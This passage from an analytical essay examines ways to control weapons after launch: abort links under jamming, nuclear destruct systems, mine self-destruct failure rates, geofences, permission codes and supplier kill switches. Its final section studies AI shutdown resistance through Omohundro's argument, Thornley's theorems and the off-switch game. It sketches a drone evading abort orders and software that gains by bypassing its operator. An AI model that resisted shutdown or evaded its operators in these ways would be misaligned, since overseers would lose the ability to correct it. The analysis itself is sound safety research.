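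Periodic authorisation will probably raise $q$, though, because the enemy has good reason to buy more jammers if jamming a drone makes it stop, and much less reason if the drone attacks regardless. Suppose the enemy responds by jamming 90 percent of links instead of 60. The army then loses 85.5 wanted missions per 100 launches, and the threshold rises from 19 to 28.5. An enemy usually can't tell which rule an approaching drone follows, so the difference might be smaller in practice. But if an army fitted periodic authorisation to all of its drones, the enemy would know that jamming could stop any of them.

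Operators also miss mistakes. If they notice only half of them, the "continue" rule leads to 4 unwanted attacks instead of 3, because one of the two that the operator could have aborted now goes ahead. Periodic authorisation leads to 1 instead of none, for the same reason. The gap between the rules is still 3 because, when the link fails, periodic authorisation stops a mistaken attack whether or not anyone has noticed the mistake. The threshold is therefore still 19. However, periodic authorisation prevents every unwanted attack only if operators notice every mistake.

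The assumption that unwanted attacks and lost links are independent is also doubtful, and a correlation could lower or raise the threshold. A long flight gives the situation on the ground more time to change and the link more time to fail, so unwanted attacks and lost links may tend to occur together. If 4 of the 5 unwanted attacks were among the 60 failed links, the threshold would fall to 14. But jammers tend to be placed near valuable equipment, so a drone that loses its link may be more likely than average to be attacking something the army especially wants to hit, which would raise the threshold.

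### The South African gun, 2007

The example also assumes that an operator with a working link has time to use it. Nobody had time to stop a gun that fired on soldiers at the South African army's training centre at Lohatlha on 12 October 2007. Eight twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns, lined up 20 metres apart, were firing at targets on the ground. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others went on firing. It then swung to the left and fired along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15, according to the defence minister's account in Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007).

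Accounts of the burst vary widely. The minister spoke of 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second, but that would be at least 7,200 rounds a minute from one barrel, far too fast for a gun like this. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives a more plausible figure of eight shells in two seconds. *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) carried an early newspaper story that the gun fired hundreds of shells until its magazine was empty, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. If the burst lasted two seconds or less, she can't have had much chance to stop it.

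People soon suspected the gun's computer, and within days ITWeb reported that the defence force was investigating a possible software glitch. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) reported that a weapons expert from Jane's, the defence publisher, thought a simple mechanical failure was more likely and said that it was "not a robot gone out of control". The minister said that the crews had set all the guns to manual, with the barrels clamped in position.

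In January 2008 a military board of inquiry agreed that the cause was mechanical. It found that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and that the manufacturer had not warned South Africa about a pin failure on a similar gun in another country. The police inquiry also ruled out software and negligence.

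Richard Young, who ran a South African defence technology company, rejected both the finding on negligence and the idea that the accident was unavoidable. He told Engelbrecht that the gun seemed to be missing its end-stops, the physical blocks that keep a gun from turning outside a set arc. He said they would also have cut off its electrical and hydraulic power. His explanation and the board's could both be true, because a pin can break on a gun that also lacks end-stops. The evidence for a mechanical cause is fairly good, since ten other guns had the same damage, but Young had only second-hand information about the end-stops.

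The software probably did not choose to attack people in this case, although early reports made it sound as if it had. An abort command would have been useless, because no one can notice the problem, decide what to do and send an order within two seconds. A metal block that limits how far the gun can turn works without anyone having to act.

### Destroying nuclear missiles after a mistaken launch

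When the United States tests a nuclear missile, the missile carries explosives that a range officer can set off by radio if it goes off course. The same kind of system destroyed the space shuttle Challenger's boosters after the shuttle broke up, and Frankel reports that an officer came within seconds of using it on the third test of the Trident II, a submarine-launched missile. Missiles ready for war carry no such device. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, say that nobody can yet recall or deactivate these missiles after launch.

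This fits badly with a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. If either country has a nuclear weapon accident that could start a war, Article 2 requires it to immediately make "every effort" to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Frankel searched archives and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of how the United States might do this for a missile already in flight.

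Frankel proposed what he called "destructive action links". Satellites and sensors at the missile fields would detect a launch and report it to a control centre. If the launch was accidental or unauthorised, the centre would send a coded destruct signal through other satellites and tell the target country what was happening. He calculated that a satellite in high orbit would need no more than 12 watts to get the signal through. Time is less of a problem than with drones. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia from the United States, and one launched from a submarine takes about half that, according to Allen and Levin. Radio reception would fail for most of the last minute, when hot gas surrounds the warhead as it falls through the atmosphere.

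It is harder to convince the target country that the warhead has been disabled. Disarming it would be the cheapest option, but the other side would still see it coming on radar and might launch its own missiles before it landed. A conventional explosion would be visible, but a government could fake one and let the warhead fly on. Frankel's most reliable proof was a very small nuclear explosion at the highest point of the warhead's flight, which the other side's satellites could confirm from the X-rays. But a nuclear explosion in space would be alarming and can damage satellites.

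The main objection is that an enemy might get the code. General Thomas Power, an early head of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, warned that informed agents could use a self-destruct mechanism to turn the missiles into duds. His command refused to fit one, for fear that the Soviet Union would blow up all the missiles in flight. Less is at stake with drones, because an army whose abort code is stolen loses some drones until it changes the code. A country whose missile destruct codes are stolen may be unable to retaliate, and an enemy who knows this may be less afraid to attack first.

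Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, argue that modern encryption has answered the objection. They say engineers could build a secure one-way link and load new codes just before launch. This is a good reply to the concern that someone could break or guess the codes, but a weaker one to Power's worry about agents, because encryption doesn't help much against someone who already has the key.

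Frankel took spies more seriously. He suggested storing the codes at separate sites, so that a spy at one site could compromise only part of the arsenal, and splitting each code between several centres. He quoted McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, as saying that "the President would want to be told that there is no risk," but accepted that no arrangement could reduce the risk to zero.

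His answer was a second code, a "disable code" that would permanently switch off a missile's destruct system. The destruct system would stay on in peacetime and in a crisis, when an accidental launch matters most. If the president made an irrevocable decision to attack, the control centre could send the disable code, even before the launch order, and a stolen destruct code would then be worthless. This largely meets Power's objection, as long as the disable code gets through before the enemy uses the destruct code. But it gives up the chance to change one's mind in a war, which is one reason Allen and Levin want an abort command. It also creates another code to guard, because someone who launched a missile without authority and had the disable code could prevent its destruction. Frankel would have kept these codes high in the chain of command.

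A recall system could also tempt leaders to take risks, as Wohlstetter's bombers might have done. Frankel expected it to make "launch on warning", the policy of firing missiles before the enemy's have landed, more believable. Leaders would gain about 20 minutes to find out whether the warning was real. He acknowledged that a president might use the system to "play chicken", but thought that unlikely given the record of the previous 40 years. Even so, a false alarm would be more dangerous if leaders launched missiles believing they could recall them.

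On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, which did not fire back. India first blamed a "technical malfunction" during maintenance (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*), but an inquiry later blamed three officers for departing from procedure (Kadidal, 2022, Janes). The Indian government told a court that the accident could have led to a "warlike situation" (The Wire, *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*). The government was defending its dismissal of one of the officers, so it had a reason to stress the danger. The missile is supersonic and has a range of 300 to 500 km, so India would have had only minutes to stop it. A destruct button at the launch site might have worked, but a request to the capital would probably have taken too long.

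After an accidental launch, the target country wants the destruct signal to get through, so it has no reason to jam it. Frankel proposed that the two superpowers launch the relay satellites together. According to Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*, the former senator Sam Nunn suggested self-destruct devices for American, Russian and other missiles in 2001, arguing that they would be cheaper and more effective against accidental launches than missile defence.

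Governments have mostly tried to prevent mistaken launches instead. According to an article from the Arms Control Association, many safeguards make it far easier to block an American missile launch than to carry one out. These safeguards are a good reason to think an unauthorised launch is unlikely, but they do not protect against a president who properly orders an attack because of a false warning. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on high clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. Allen and Levin argue that if the Soviet Union had retaliated, its leaders would have discovered the mistake within minutes, while their missiles were still in the air, but would have had no way to stop them.

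## Timers, area limits and permission codes

An abort command depends on a signal, which an enemy can jam. People can also limit a weapon before launch, with a timer that makes it harmless after a set period, a boundary it must not cross, or a code required to arm it. These controls work without a live link during the attack, but they cannot account for anything that changes after launch.

### The 1907 rules for mines and torpedoes

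A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, so one that drifts away from where a navy laid it can sink a neutral merchant ship as easily as a warship. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines begins with three rules to make such weapons harmless. An unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it, an anchored mine as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo once it has missed.

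Only the first rule requires a timer. Under the second, the mooring works much like periodic authorisation, because the mine stays live only while the cable holds. An enemy could therefore disarm an anchored mine by cutting its cable, and the governments that agreed to the convention evidently accepted this to protect neutral ships.

An hour was a fairly tight limit for a drifting mine, because a current of one metre a second carries it 3.6 km in that time. A drone flying at 30 metres a second would cover 108 km, so the same timer would barely confine it.

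The convention also had large gaps. It applied only if every country fighting the war was a party to it, and countries without suitable mines had to convert their existing ones "as soon as possible", with no deadline. It does not cover modern influence mines, which can detect a ship without touching it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article on its history, the convention has never strictly applied in any war, but it influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally.

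### How many mines may fail under the 1996 standard

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on landmines and booby-traps, sets a numerical standard for anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from a distance with aircraft, artillery or rockets. Each mine must have a self-destruction mechanism, which blows it up after a set time, and a self-deactivation feature, which disables it when an essential component, such as the battery, runs out for good.

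| Time after laying | Treaty limit | Out of 10,000 activated mines |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | At most 10% may fail to self-destruct | Up to 1,000 have not blown up |
| 120 days | At most 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine | Up to 10 still work |

Self-deactivation must disable at least 990 mines if self-destruction fails in 1,000, but at least 90 if it fails in only 100. Designers can therefore make up for a mediocre self-destruct mechanism with a very good back-up.

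After 120 days, people living nearby still need somebody to clear all 1,000 mines, because the 990 deactivated ones contain explosive and look the same as the 10 that work.

The treaty's percentages also apply only to "activated" mines. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on tests of the Gator, a US system that scatters mines from the air. About 99 percent of the mines survived hitting the ground, and 95 percent of the surviving anti-personnel mines armed. At those rates, 10,000 anti-personnel mines would leave 100 broken, 495 unarmed and 9,405 activated.

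Mines against vehicles have no numerical limit. An army that scatters them from a distance only has to fit them with these mechanisms "to the extent feasible". Anti-personnel mines laid by hand are exempt if soldiers fence, mark and monitor the area, and clear it before they leave.

The protocol also restricts mines that resist being disarmed. Some mines have an anti-handling device, which sets off the explosive when someone tampers with the mine. The protocol allows armies to use a self-deactivating mine with such a device only if the device cannot keep working after the mine itself has stopped.

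### Failure rates in tests and in war

American scatterable mines need two signals at launch to arm, usually a physical one such as spin and an electronic one that also starts the self-destruct timer. Once armed, the mines test their own circuits, and about 0.5 percent fail and blow up at once. The rest stay active until something sets them off or the timer runs out. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces set the timers to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days.

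The Pentagon's mine programme office told the GAO that self-destruction worked 99.99 percent of the time. It had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years, and no live ones remained afterwards. The US Army's 1998 field manual, however, states that 2 to 5 percent fail to self-destruct as intended.

American forces reported using about 118,000 of these mines in the Gulf War. At the programme office's failure rate, about 12 should have been left over. Conventional Munitions Systems, a company that cleared one of seven sectors of the battlefield in Kuwait, reported finding 1,977.

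The Department of Defense replied, with good reason, that the company had misidentified some of what it found. The company had reported 746 duds of one artillery-fired anti-tank mine, although American forces had fired only 432. Its count for another artillery-fired mine is also suspicious, because 185 duds out of 432 would mean that 43 percent had failed. Either the company confused one mine with another, or the records of what American forces fired were incomplete.

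But even without the artillery mines, the company found 1,046 Gator duds, about 90 times as many as the programme office's 99.99 percent figure would predict for the whole war. The programme's own manager had visited the clearance work and thought the company's records were thorough and accurate. The GAO also noted that the Pentagon had used the same data in its own study. The duds found in this sector alone were about 0.9 percent of all the Gators American forces reported dropping, and nobody knows how many lay in Iraq.

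| Weapon and evidence | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| American scatterable mines, programme office's claim | 0.01% |
| American scatterable mines, 1998 field manual | 2–5% |
| Gator mines left in one sector of Kuwait | At least 0.9%, if the counts are right |
| Artillery-fired anti-tank mines, US Army study of 2000 | Over 7% or over 10%, depending on the fuze |
| M85 bomblets in Lebanon, 2006 | About 10% |

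A failure rate of 0.9 percent would be well within the treaty's 10 percent limit. The company's count gives little evidence about the second limit, because it does not show how many of the duds could still work as mines after 120 days. Its workers reported seeing what they thought were Gators explode more than a year after the war with no apparent trigger, and they suspected the desert heat. If they were right, the explosive was still dangerous long after the batteries should have died.

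The M85 is a bomblet, one of many small explosives that a single shell or rocket scatters. It should explode on impact, and it has a self-destruct mechanism in case it doesn't. Manufacturers and some governments claimed that fewer than 1 percent failed. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined places in southern Lebanon that Israel had attacked with the weapon in 2006. At the three sites with the best data, 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 percent of the bomblets had failed.

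Tests had missed this partly because armies held them on hard ground, where the impact fuze usually worked and the self-destruct mechanism was rarely needed. In combat, some bomblets hit each other or were damaged as they left the shell. This could stop a bomblet from arming, and then neither the impact fuze nor the self-destruct mechanism could work. A back-up is much less useful if the same damage disables both mechanisms. Mines that deactivate when their battery runs down are less vulnerable to this problem, because the battery runs down even if the rest of the mine is damaged.

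The failure rate can also vary greatly depending on what officials count as a failure. In one American test of a mine system called Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed (about 12 percent), but the testers listed only one (about 0.2 percent) as a dud that could explode. King and colleagues reject this distinction for bomblets because rough handling can arm and detonate an unarmed one.

Even a very low failure rate leaves many unexploded weapons behind if an army uses enough of them. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re Release*, published with a new release of the M85 study, estimates that a 1 percent failure rate would have left roughly 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon. Drones now pose a similar problem. If 1 percent of 2 million small drones came down with a live charge, there would be 20,000 to clear. A flat battery ends a drone's flight but may not make its explosive safe, so self-deactivation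 has to disable the charge as well.

A timer also gives no protection before it runs out. In March 2026 a man near the Iranian city of Shiraz picked up a mine that had landed near his car, and it killed him, according to reports in Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons': Evidence Reveals US May Be Dropping Landmines on Iran* (2026). The investigative group Bellingcat thought photographs from the area showed Gator anti-tank mines, which the United States was the only country in the fighting known to have. The campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor later said only that American forces "may have used" them, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). If the mine was a Gator, it could have killed him even with a working self-destruct timer.

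### Limits on place, time and type of target

A drone's crew can confine it to an area with a geofence, a boundary that software compares with the drone's estimated position. They can also set the hours when it may attack and restrict it to one type of target. The Harpy's library of radar signals, for example, restricts it to radars. If the drone leaves the area or the period ends, it can no longer attack.

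These limits work best together. Suppose an area contains 10 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, and the software recognises 90 percent of the tanks but mistakes 2 percent of the civilian vehicles for tanks. On average, it would pick out 9 tanks and 4 civilian vehicles, so 31 percent of its targets would be civilian. If the crew used the same software in a smaller area with the same tanks but only 20 civilian vehicles, the expected number of civilian vehicles mistaken for tanks would fall to 0.4, or about 4 percent of the targets.

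A geofence is only as accurate as the drone's estimate of its own position. Suppose the permitted area is a circle with a radius of 2 km, and the estimate can be wrong by 300 metres. To be sure the drone stays inside, the crew has to set a radius of 1.7 km, which gives up 28 percent of the area. If the error can reach 1 km, the crew has to give up 75 percent. Errors tend to grow during a long flight without satellite navigation, so a drone may need a wider margin at the end of its search than at the beginning.

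Spoofing is worse because the error can be much larger than the crew allowed for. A drone that accepts a false position may attack outside its area or switch itself off inside it. A geofence would have been useful on the Ukrainian drones that strayed into the Baltic states, but the jamming and spoofing that sent them off course could also have stopped the fence from working.

Designers can make a drone switch itself off whenever its position is too uncertain. This protects people outside the area, but it gives the enemy a new reason to jam satellite navigation, much as periodic authorisation gives them a reason to jam the link. Navigating by camera reduces the problem. A timer also helps, since jamming does not stop an onboard clock. A drone flying at 30 metres a second with a ten-minute timer can't travel more than 18 km through the air, even if its software is wrong about where it is.

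Even a drone that obeys all of its limits can attack people who have surrendered. If a tank's crew climbs out and raises their hands, the tank is still a permitted target in a permitted place and at a permitted time. The software could look for signs of surrender, but then it would be making a new judgement during the attack instead of applying a limit that people had set. The drone's sensors may also be unable to detect a ceasefire. If one begins when the drone's timer has eight minutes left, the drone can keep attacking for those eight minutes. A shorter timer reduces this risk but also gives the drone less time to find a legitimate target.

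### Permission codes

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied forces operated many of the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts, so a thief can't try every code.

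A permission code protects against theft and against a crew that decides to use a weapon without orders. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that it limits individuals but not the military as a whole. A president who orders an attack by mistake can still have the correct code sent.

Once the crew has launched an unlocked missile, the lock has no further effect. Changing the code at headquarters does not affect a missile that has already been unlocked. Engineers could design the missile to require a second code in flight, but then it would need a receiver and a working link, like a weapon with periodic authorisation.

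Permission codes on drones could serve the same limited purpose. An enemy who captured a crate of drones could not easily use them against their former owners, and a commander could control which units launched them. Codes would have done little to protect the residents of Kherson if, as the UN Commission of Inquiry concluded, the attacks followed a state policy, because superiors who wanted those attacks would have supplied the codes. Codes also slow soldiers down. Many tanks start without a key because soldiers lose keys in battle, and drone crews under fire might well defeat the purpose of a code by writing it on the drone.

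### Active shields and the problem of proof

An active shield is a weapon with built-in limits that prevent or restrict its use for attack. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea in 1987, and Patell and Guest revived it as a way for the United States to reassure its rivals if powerful AI gave it weapons that could threaten their survival. If those weapons could fire only after an enemy attack, rivals would have less reason to start a war before the United States acquired them. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to it today.

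The rival would first have to believe that the limit was real. An inspector could find the right software on a weapon, but the owner might change it after the inspector left. The owner might also secretly build other weapons without the limit. Patell and Guest therefore think that a country would need ways to detect tampering and unrestricted replacements. Shields would also have to make up a large enough part of the owner's arsenal, because a country with a thousand shields and a thousand ordinary missiles could still attack with the missiles.

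The owner also has a reason not to allow a thorough inspection. A rival who learns exactly what unlocks the weapon could keep it locked by hiding the beginning of an attack or jamming the sensors that should detect it. The owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapon for a first strike. Patell and Guest expect each side to argue for unlocking conditions that it secretly knows how to fake.

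They consider a geofence more promising, because a weapon can detect its own location more easily than an attack on its country. Their example is an American nuclear missile that would disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. This would be simpler to build, but the rival would still have to trust software that the owner could replace. Physical limits are probably easier to prove. A rival can check that an interceptor is too small to carry enough fuel to reach the rival's cities, and the owner cannot change that with a software update.

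Patell and Guest make a reasonable case that a shield does not have to be perfect. If the limit makes a first strike likely to fail, that may be enough to reassure a rival that is unsure about American intentions. This seems right for governments that already partly trust each other, but a government that expects an attack will pay more attention to the weapons it has not seen.

### Switches in the hands of suppliers

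In the summer of 2014, the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with American tanks, helicopters and other equipment from three Iraqi army divisions. ISIS used some of this equipment to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces, and the United States then bombed weapons it had supplied. Later that year, Jonathan Zittrain (2014), a law professor at Harvard, argued in *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* that exporters should consider building in a way to disable such weapons remotely.

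His simplest design is a weapon, such as a tank or missile, that stops working after a certain date unless it receives a coded renewal from a satellite. Renewals would arrive routinely unless someone had stolen the weapon. This is periodic authorisation again, but with intervals of perhaps weeks instead of seconds. Jamming would be much less of a problem, because an enemy would have to block every renewal for weeks to disable a tank. However, a captured tank would keep working until its authorisation expired. ISIS took the dam about eight weeks after Mosul, so a 30-day expiry would have disabled weapons captured in Mosul before then.

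Zittrain's Scientific American essay considers three possible holders of the switch. The least controversial is the army that bought the weapons, which could disable any it lost. The supplying government could also hold it, which Zittrain admits would turn weapons into "a service rather than a product". The third is the UN Security Council, although he expects China or Russia would usually veto its use. He also mentions a proposal to give Syrian rebels anti-aircraft missiles that would use satellite navigation to work only inside the war zone.

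Zittrain raised several of the objections himself. The switch might fail, or an enemy might hack it and disable an army in the middle of a battle. Many buyers would go to another supplier. Governments might export more weapons because they trusted the switches, and if someone then found a way round them, the result would be worse than having no switches. He compared the idea with the remote lock on iPhones, which thieves stole much less often after Apple introduced it. But a phone thief usually wants a quick sale, while an armed group may have months, a workshop and foreign help to replace the electronics.

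Such a switch suits some weapons much better than others. In Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, Zittrain named tanks, anti-aircraft missiles, helicopters and jets as likely candidates. He said a switch would be a smaller change for equipment that already relied on communications. Cheap drones are harder to control this way, because anyone who can build one from commercial parts can leave the switch out.

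In early 2025, European politicians and commentators worried that the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied in March 2025 that the aircraft had a kill switch. No public evidence contradicts the denial, but outsiders cannot easily verify it. Proving that a fighter has no kill switch, like proving that a country's active shield does have a limit, requires access to software that governments want to keep secret.

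The United States may be able to restrict how its allies use the F-35 even without a hidden switch in the aircraft. Most of these allies depend on American spare parts, software updates and data about enemy radars. If these stopped, the aircraft would keep flying for a time but gradually become less useful. Withholding them would not stop an attack already under way, but it could make a long war much harder to fight.

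Elon Musk's company SpaceX can immediately cut a user's link to Starlink, its satellite internet service, and this power has been controversial. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet in Crimea. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally reported that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast during the attack. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it, and Isaacson corrected his account. In both versions a private individual decided whether the boats could reach their targets, although the difference matters for judging Musk's conduct.

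Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a separate cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the autumn of 2022, including in parts of Kherson region. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Russian forces had also been using smuggled terminals, some of them on drones, so in early 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government restricted service in Ukraine to terminals on an approved list. This resembles Zittrain's proposal and helped Ukraine, but the same control over which terminals work can also leave an army without communications.

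The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of whether an AI company could do the same with a model. In court papers that March, the government argued that Anthropic might disable its model or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought its limits on use were being crossed. An Anthropic executive replied in a sworn declaration that the company had no remote switch and no access to the military's systems, and that it could not update the model there without the government's approval.

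If that description is accurate, Anthropic could not stop the model already in use. The government's concern about changed behaviour is harder to dismiss, because a company decides how to train a model before delivering it. A model trained to refuse certain tasks will still refuse them on a computer with no outside connection. The military can test for refusals before it deploys the model, but tests can't cover every situation the model will encounter.

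## AI software that works against being shut down

Companies deliberately train models to refuse certain tasks, but software could learn to resist being shut down without anyone intending it. This could happen because software that chooses its actions to serve a goal will usually do worse at that goal if someone stops it. The software would have to take its own shutdown into account, however, and no publicly described weapon is known to do that.

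### Why a goal might be enough

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) claimed that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off even though nobody had programmed it to. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later article on his website, explains the reasoning. The robot gives each possible future a score, called its utility, which rises with the number of games it wins. An unplugged robot wins no games, so that future scores very low. If the robot always takes the action with the highest expected score, it will prevent the unplugging when it can do so with little effort.

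A robot built to win games has a reason to resist being switched off even without an instinct for self-preservation, because it has to stay on to win. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding this. Some critics have argued that a machine has no reason to resist unless someone programs it with such an instinct.

The argument applies only to software that can represent shutdown as something that could happen, predict that shutdown would hurt its goal, take an action that makes shutdown less likely, and choose between actions by comparing their predicted results. A thermostat has a goal of sorts but can't do any of these things.

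Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that a system may have several goals. If one of them is to respect what people want, that goal may count against staying on, and the outcome depends on how much weight each goal has. This is a good reply for a general-purpose assistant, but it is less reassuring for a weapon whose designers have told its software only to destroy as many targets as possible.

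### What Thornley's theorems add

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proved three theorems in *The shutdown problem* to make the difficulty precise. The theorems are about agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. He uses "prefers" to mean that an agent acts as though it has a preference.

The First Theorem is about an agent that can try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, try to cause a press, or leave the button alone. For example, the chance of a press might be 10 percent if the agent tries to prevent it, 90 percent if it tries to cause it, and 50 percent if it does neither. If six conditions hold, an agent that prefers to stay on will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers to shut down will reliably try to cause it.

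| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Adding or removing other options does not change which of two options the agent prefers |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would do at the next step and uses the prediction to choose now |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent treats two histories as equally good if they differ only in whether it tampered with the button |
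| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers |

The proof depends mostly on probabilities. Preventing the button press moves 40 percentage points of probability from the worse outcome to the better one, and in this setting the agent gives up nothing by doing it. Most of the conditions are hard to give up. For example, an agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead, and Thornley doubts that it could be useful.

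The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about shutdown, but the Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have one. It adds a condition called Completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or treats them as exactly equal. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts, on either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer on runs of the same length. If it treats 5 facts on a short run as equal to 3 on a long run, it must prefer 4 on a long run to 5 on a short one. Of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one, the agent can be indifferent in at most 6. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference that could make it interfere with the button.

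Interfering with shutdown usually takes time or energy, which might discourage an agent from doing it. The Third Theorem shows why designers can't rely on this if the agent is patient, meaning that it accepts less now for more later. (The theorem keeps Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence, and assumes that only the results at each step and the time of shutdown matter.) Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts in the next step than 50 in this one. It will then give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. A more patient agent would give up even more, but patience also helps make an agent useful.

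A drone that behaved like this might pass up a target and fly behind a hill, where abort orders could not reach it, so that it could attack several targets later. This would only work for a drone that can attack more than once, or for software that directs many drones. A loitering munition destroys itself in its first attack, so it could not make later ones.

During training, designers could penalise an agent for tampering with its shutdown button, but Thornley thinks this is at most part of a solution. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still mislead the person who presses it, make a decoy button or get another agent to block it. Its aversion to tampering might also be too weak to stop it when the gain from tampering is unusually large.

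Thornley has explored giving up Completeness instead, so that the agent has no preference between runs of different lengths. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in this way to collect coins in small grid worlds. He objects that such agents perform worse. When pressing a button would lengthen the game and let them collect more coins, they press it only about half the time, however many coins they miss. For a weapon, that loss seems worth accepting, because the army can decide how long a mission lasts and does not need the software to extend it.

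Thorstad also argues that the First Theorem leaves out what an agent can learn from a request to stop. For example, his dog wants to eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when he asks. A request to stop gives an agent new evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that respects human wishes does not treat tampering and obeying as equally good. Thorstad mainly asks whether the theorems show that humans would struggle to stop an AI system from causing an existential catastrophe, and he is right that they don't without further assumptions. But a weapon that ignores a single abort order can kill people, so the standard for weapons has to be higher. A request to stop is also weaker evidence of a mistake if the enemy might have sent it.

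### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a machine would benefit from leaving its off switch working. The machine is built to serve a human's interests but is unsure how good a proposed action would be for that human. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human allow it or switch the machine off. The model assigns a value of 0 to switching off, whether the machine or the human does it.

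Suppose the proposed action is an attack that is worth +10 to the operator with probability 0.8 (it hits a legitimate target) and −30 with probability 0.2 (it hits something the operator would never have attacked). Acting without asking is worth

$$0.8\times 10-0.2\times 30=2$$

A perfectly informed operator would allow every good attack and stop every bad one, so deferring to the operator is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The machine gains 6 by not disabling the switch.

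Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, for a machine, deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting or switching itself off. Deferring is better if the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. If the machine is certain of the action's value, the human's decision gives it no new information, and any chance of human error makes deferring worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly found that a machine dealing with an imperfect human will disable its switch if it is certain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

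Suppose an enemy can also press the switch, and blocks a good attack with probability $s$. Deferring is then worth $8(1-s)$, which is less than 2 when $s$ is above 0.75.

| Who can stop the attack | Value of deferring | Compared with acting without asking (2) |
|---|---|---|
| A perfectly informed operator | 8 | Better |
| An operator who wrongly stops 10% of good attacks and misses half of the bad ones | 4.2 | Better |
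| A rushed operator who wrongly stops 20% of good attacks and misses 80% of the bad ones | 1.6 | Worse |
| A perfectly informed operator, and an enemy who blocks 60% of good attacks | 3.2 | Better |
| A perfectly informed operator, and an enemy who blocks 75% of good attacks | 2 | Equal |
| A perfectly informed operator, and an enemy who blocks 90% of good attacks | 0.8 | Worse |

The operator's decision is valuable because the machine can learn from it whether the attack is a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a lightning strike, which switches a machine off without giving it any information about its plan. A shutdown by an enemy can be a worse guide than one by lightning, because the enemy has most reason to stop the attacks that the operator most wants.

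More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the attack is good, $G$ its value if it is good and $B$ the harm if it is bad. Acting without asking is better once

$$s>\frac{(1-p)B}{pG}$$

If the software is 95 percent sure of its target instead of 80 percent, the threshold falls from 75 percent to about 16 percent. Overconfident software would therefore have a reason to bypass its operator even if the enemy rarely interfered. The threshold also depends on the harm assigned to a bad attack. If the software is 80 percent sure and a bad attack counts as −40 or worse, the threshold is at least 100 percent, so the software never gains by bypassing the operator, however often the enemy presses the switch.

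The enemy can interfere by sending a false order or jamming the link. Authentication makes false orders rarer, which lowers $s$ and gives the software less reason to bypass the switch. Jamming has the same effect as pressing the switch only if the weapon stops when it receives no signal, as it does under periodic authorisation. The game leaves out the option of obeying any genuine order but carrying on if none can arrive. If jamming cuts a share $q$ of the links, this option is worth 8 when the link works and 2 when it doesn't, or $8-6q$ on average. With 90 percent of links jammed, it is worth 2.6, which is still better than ignoring the operator.

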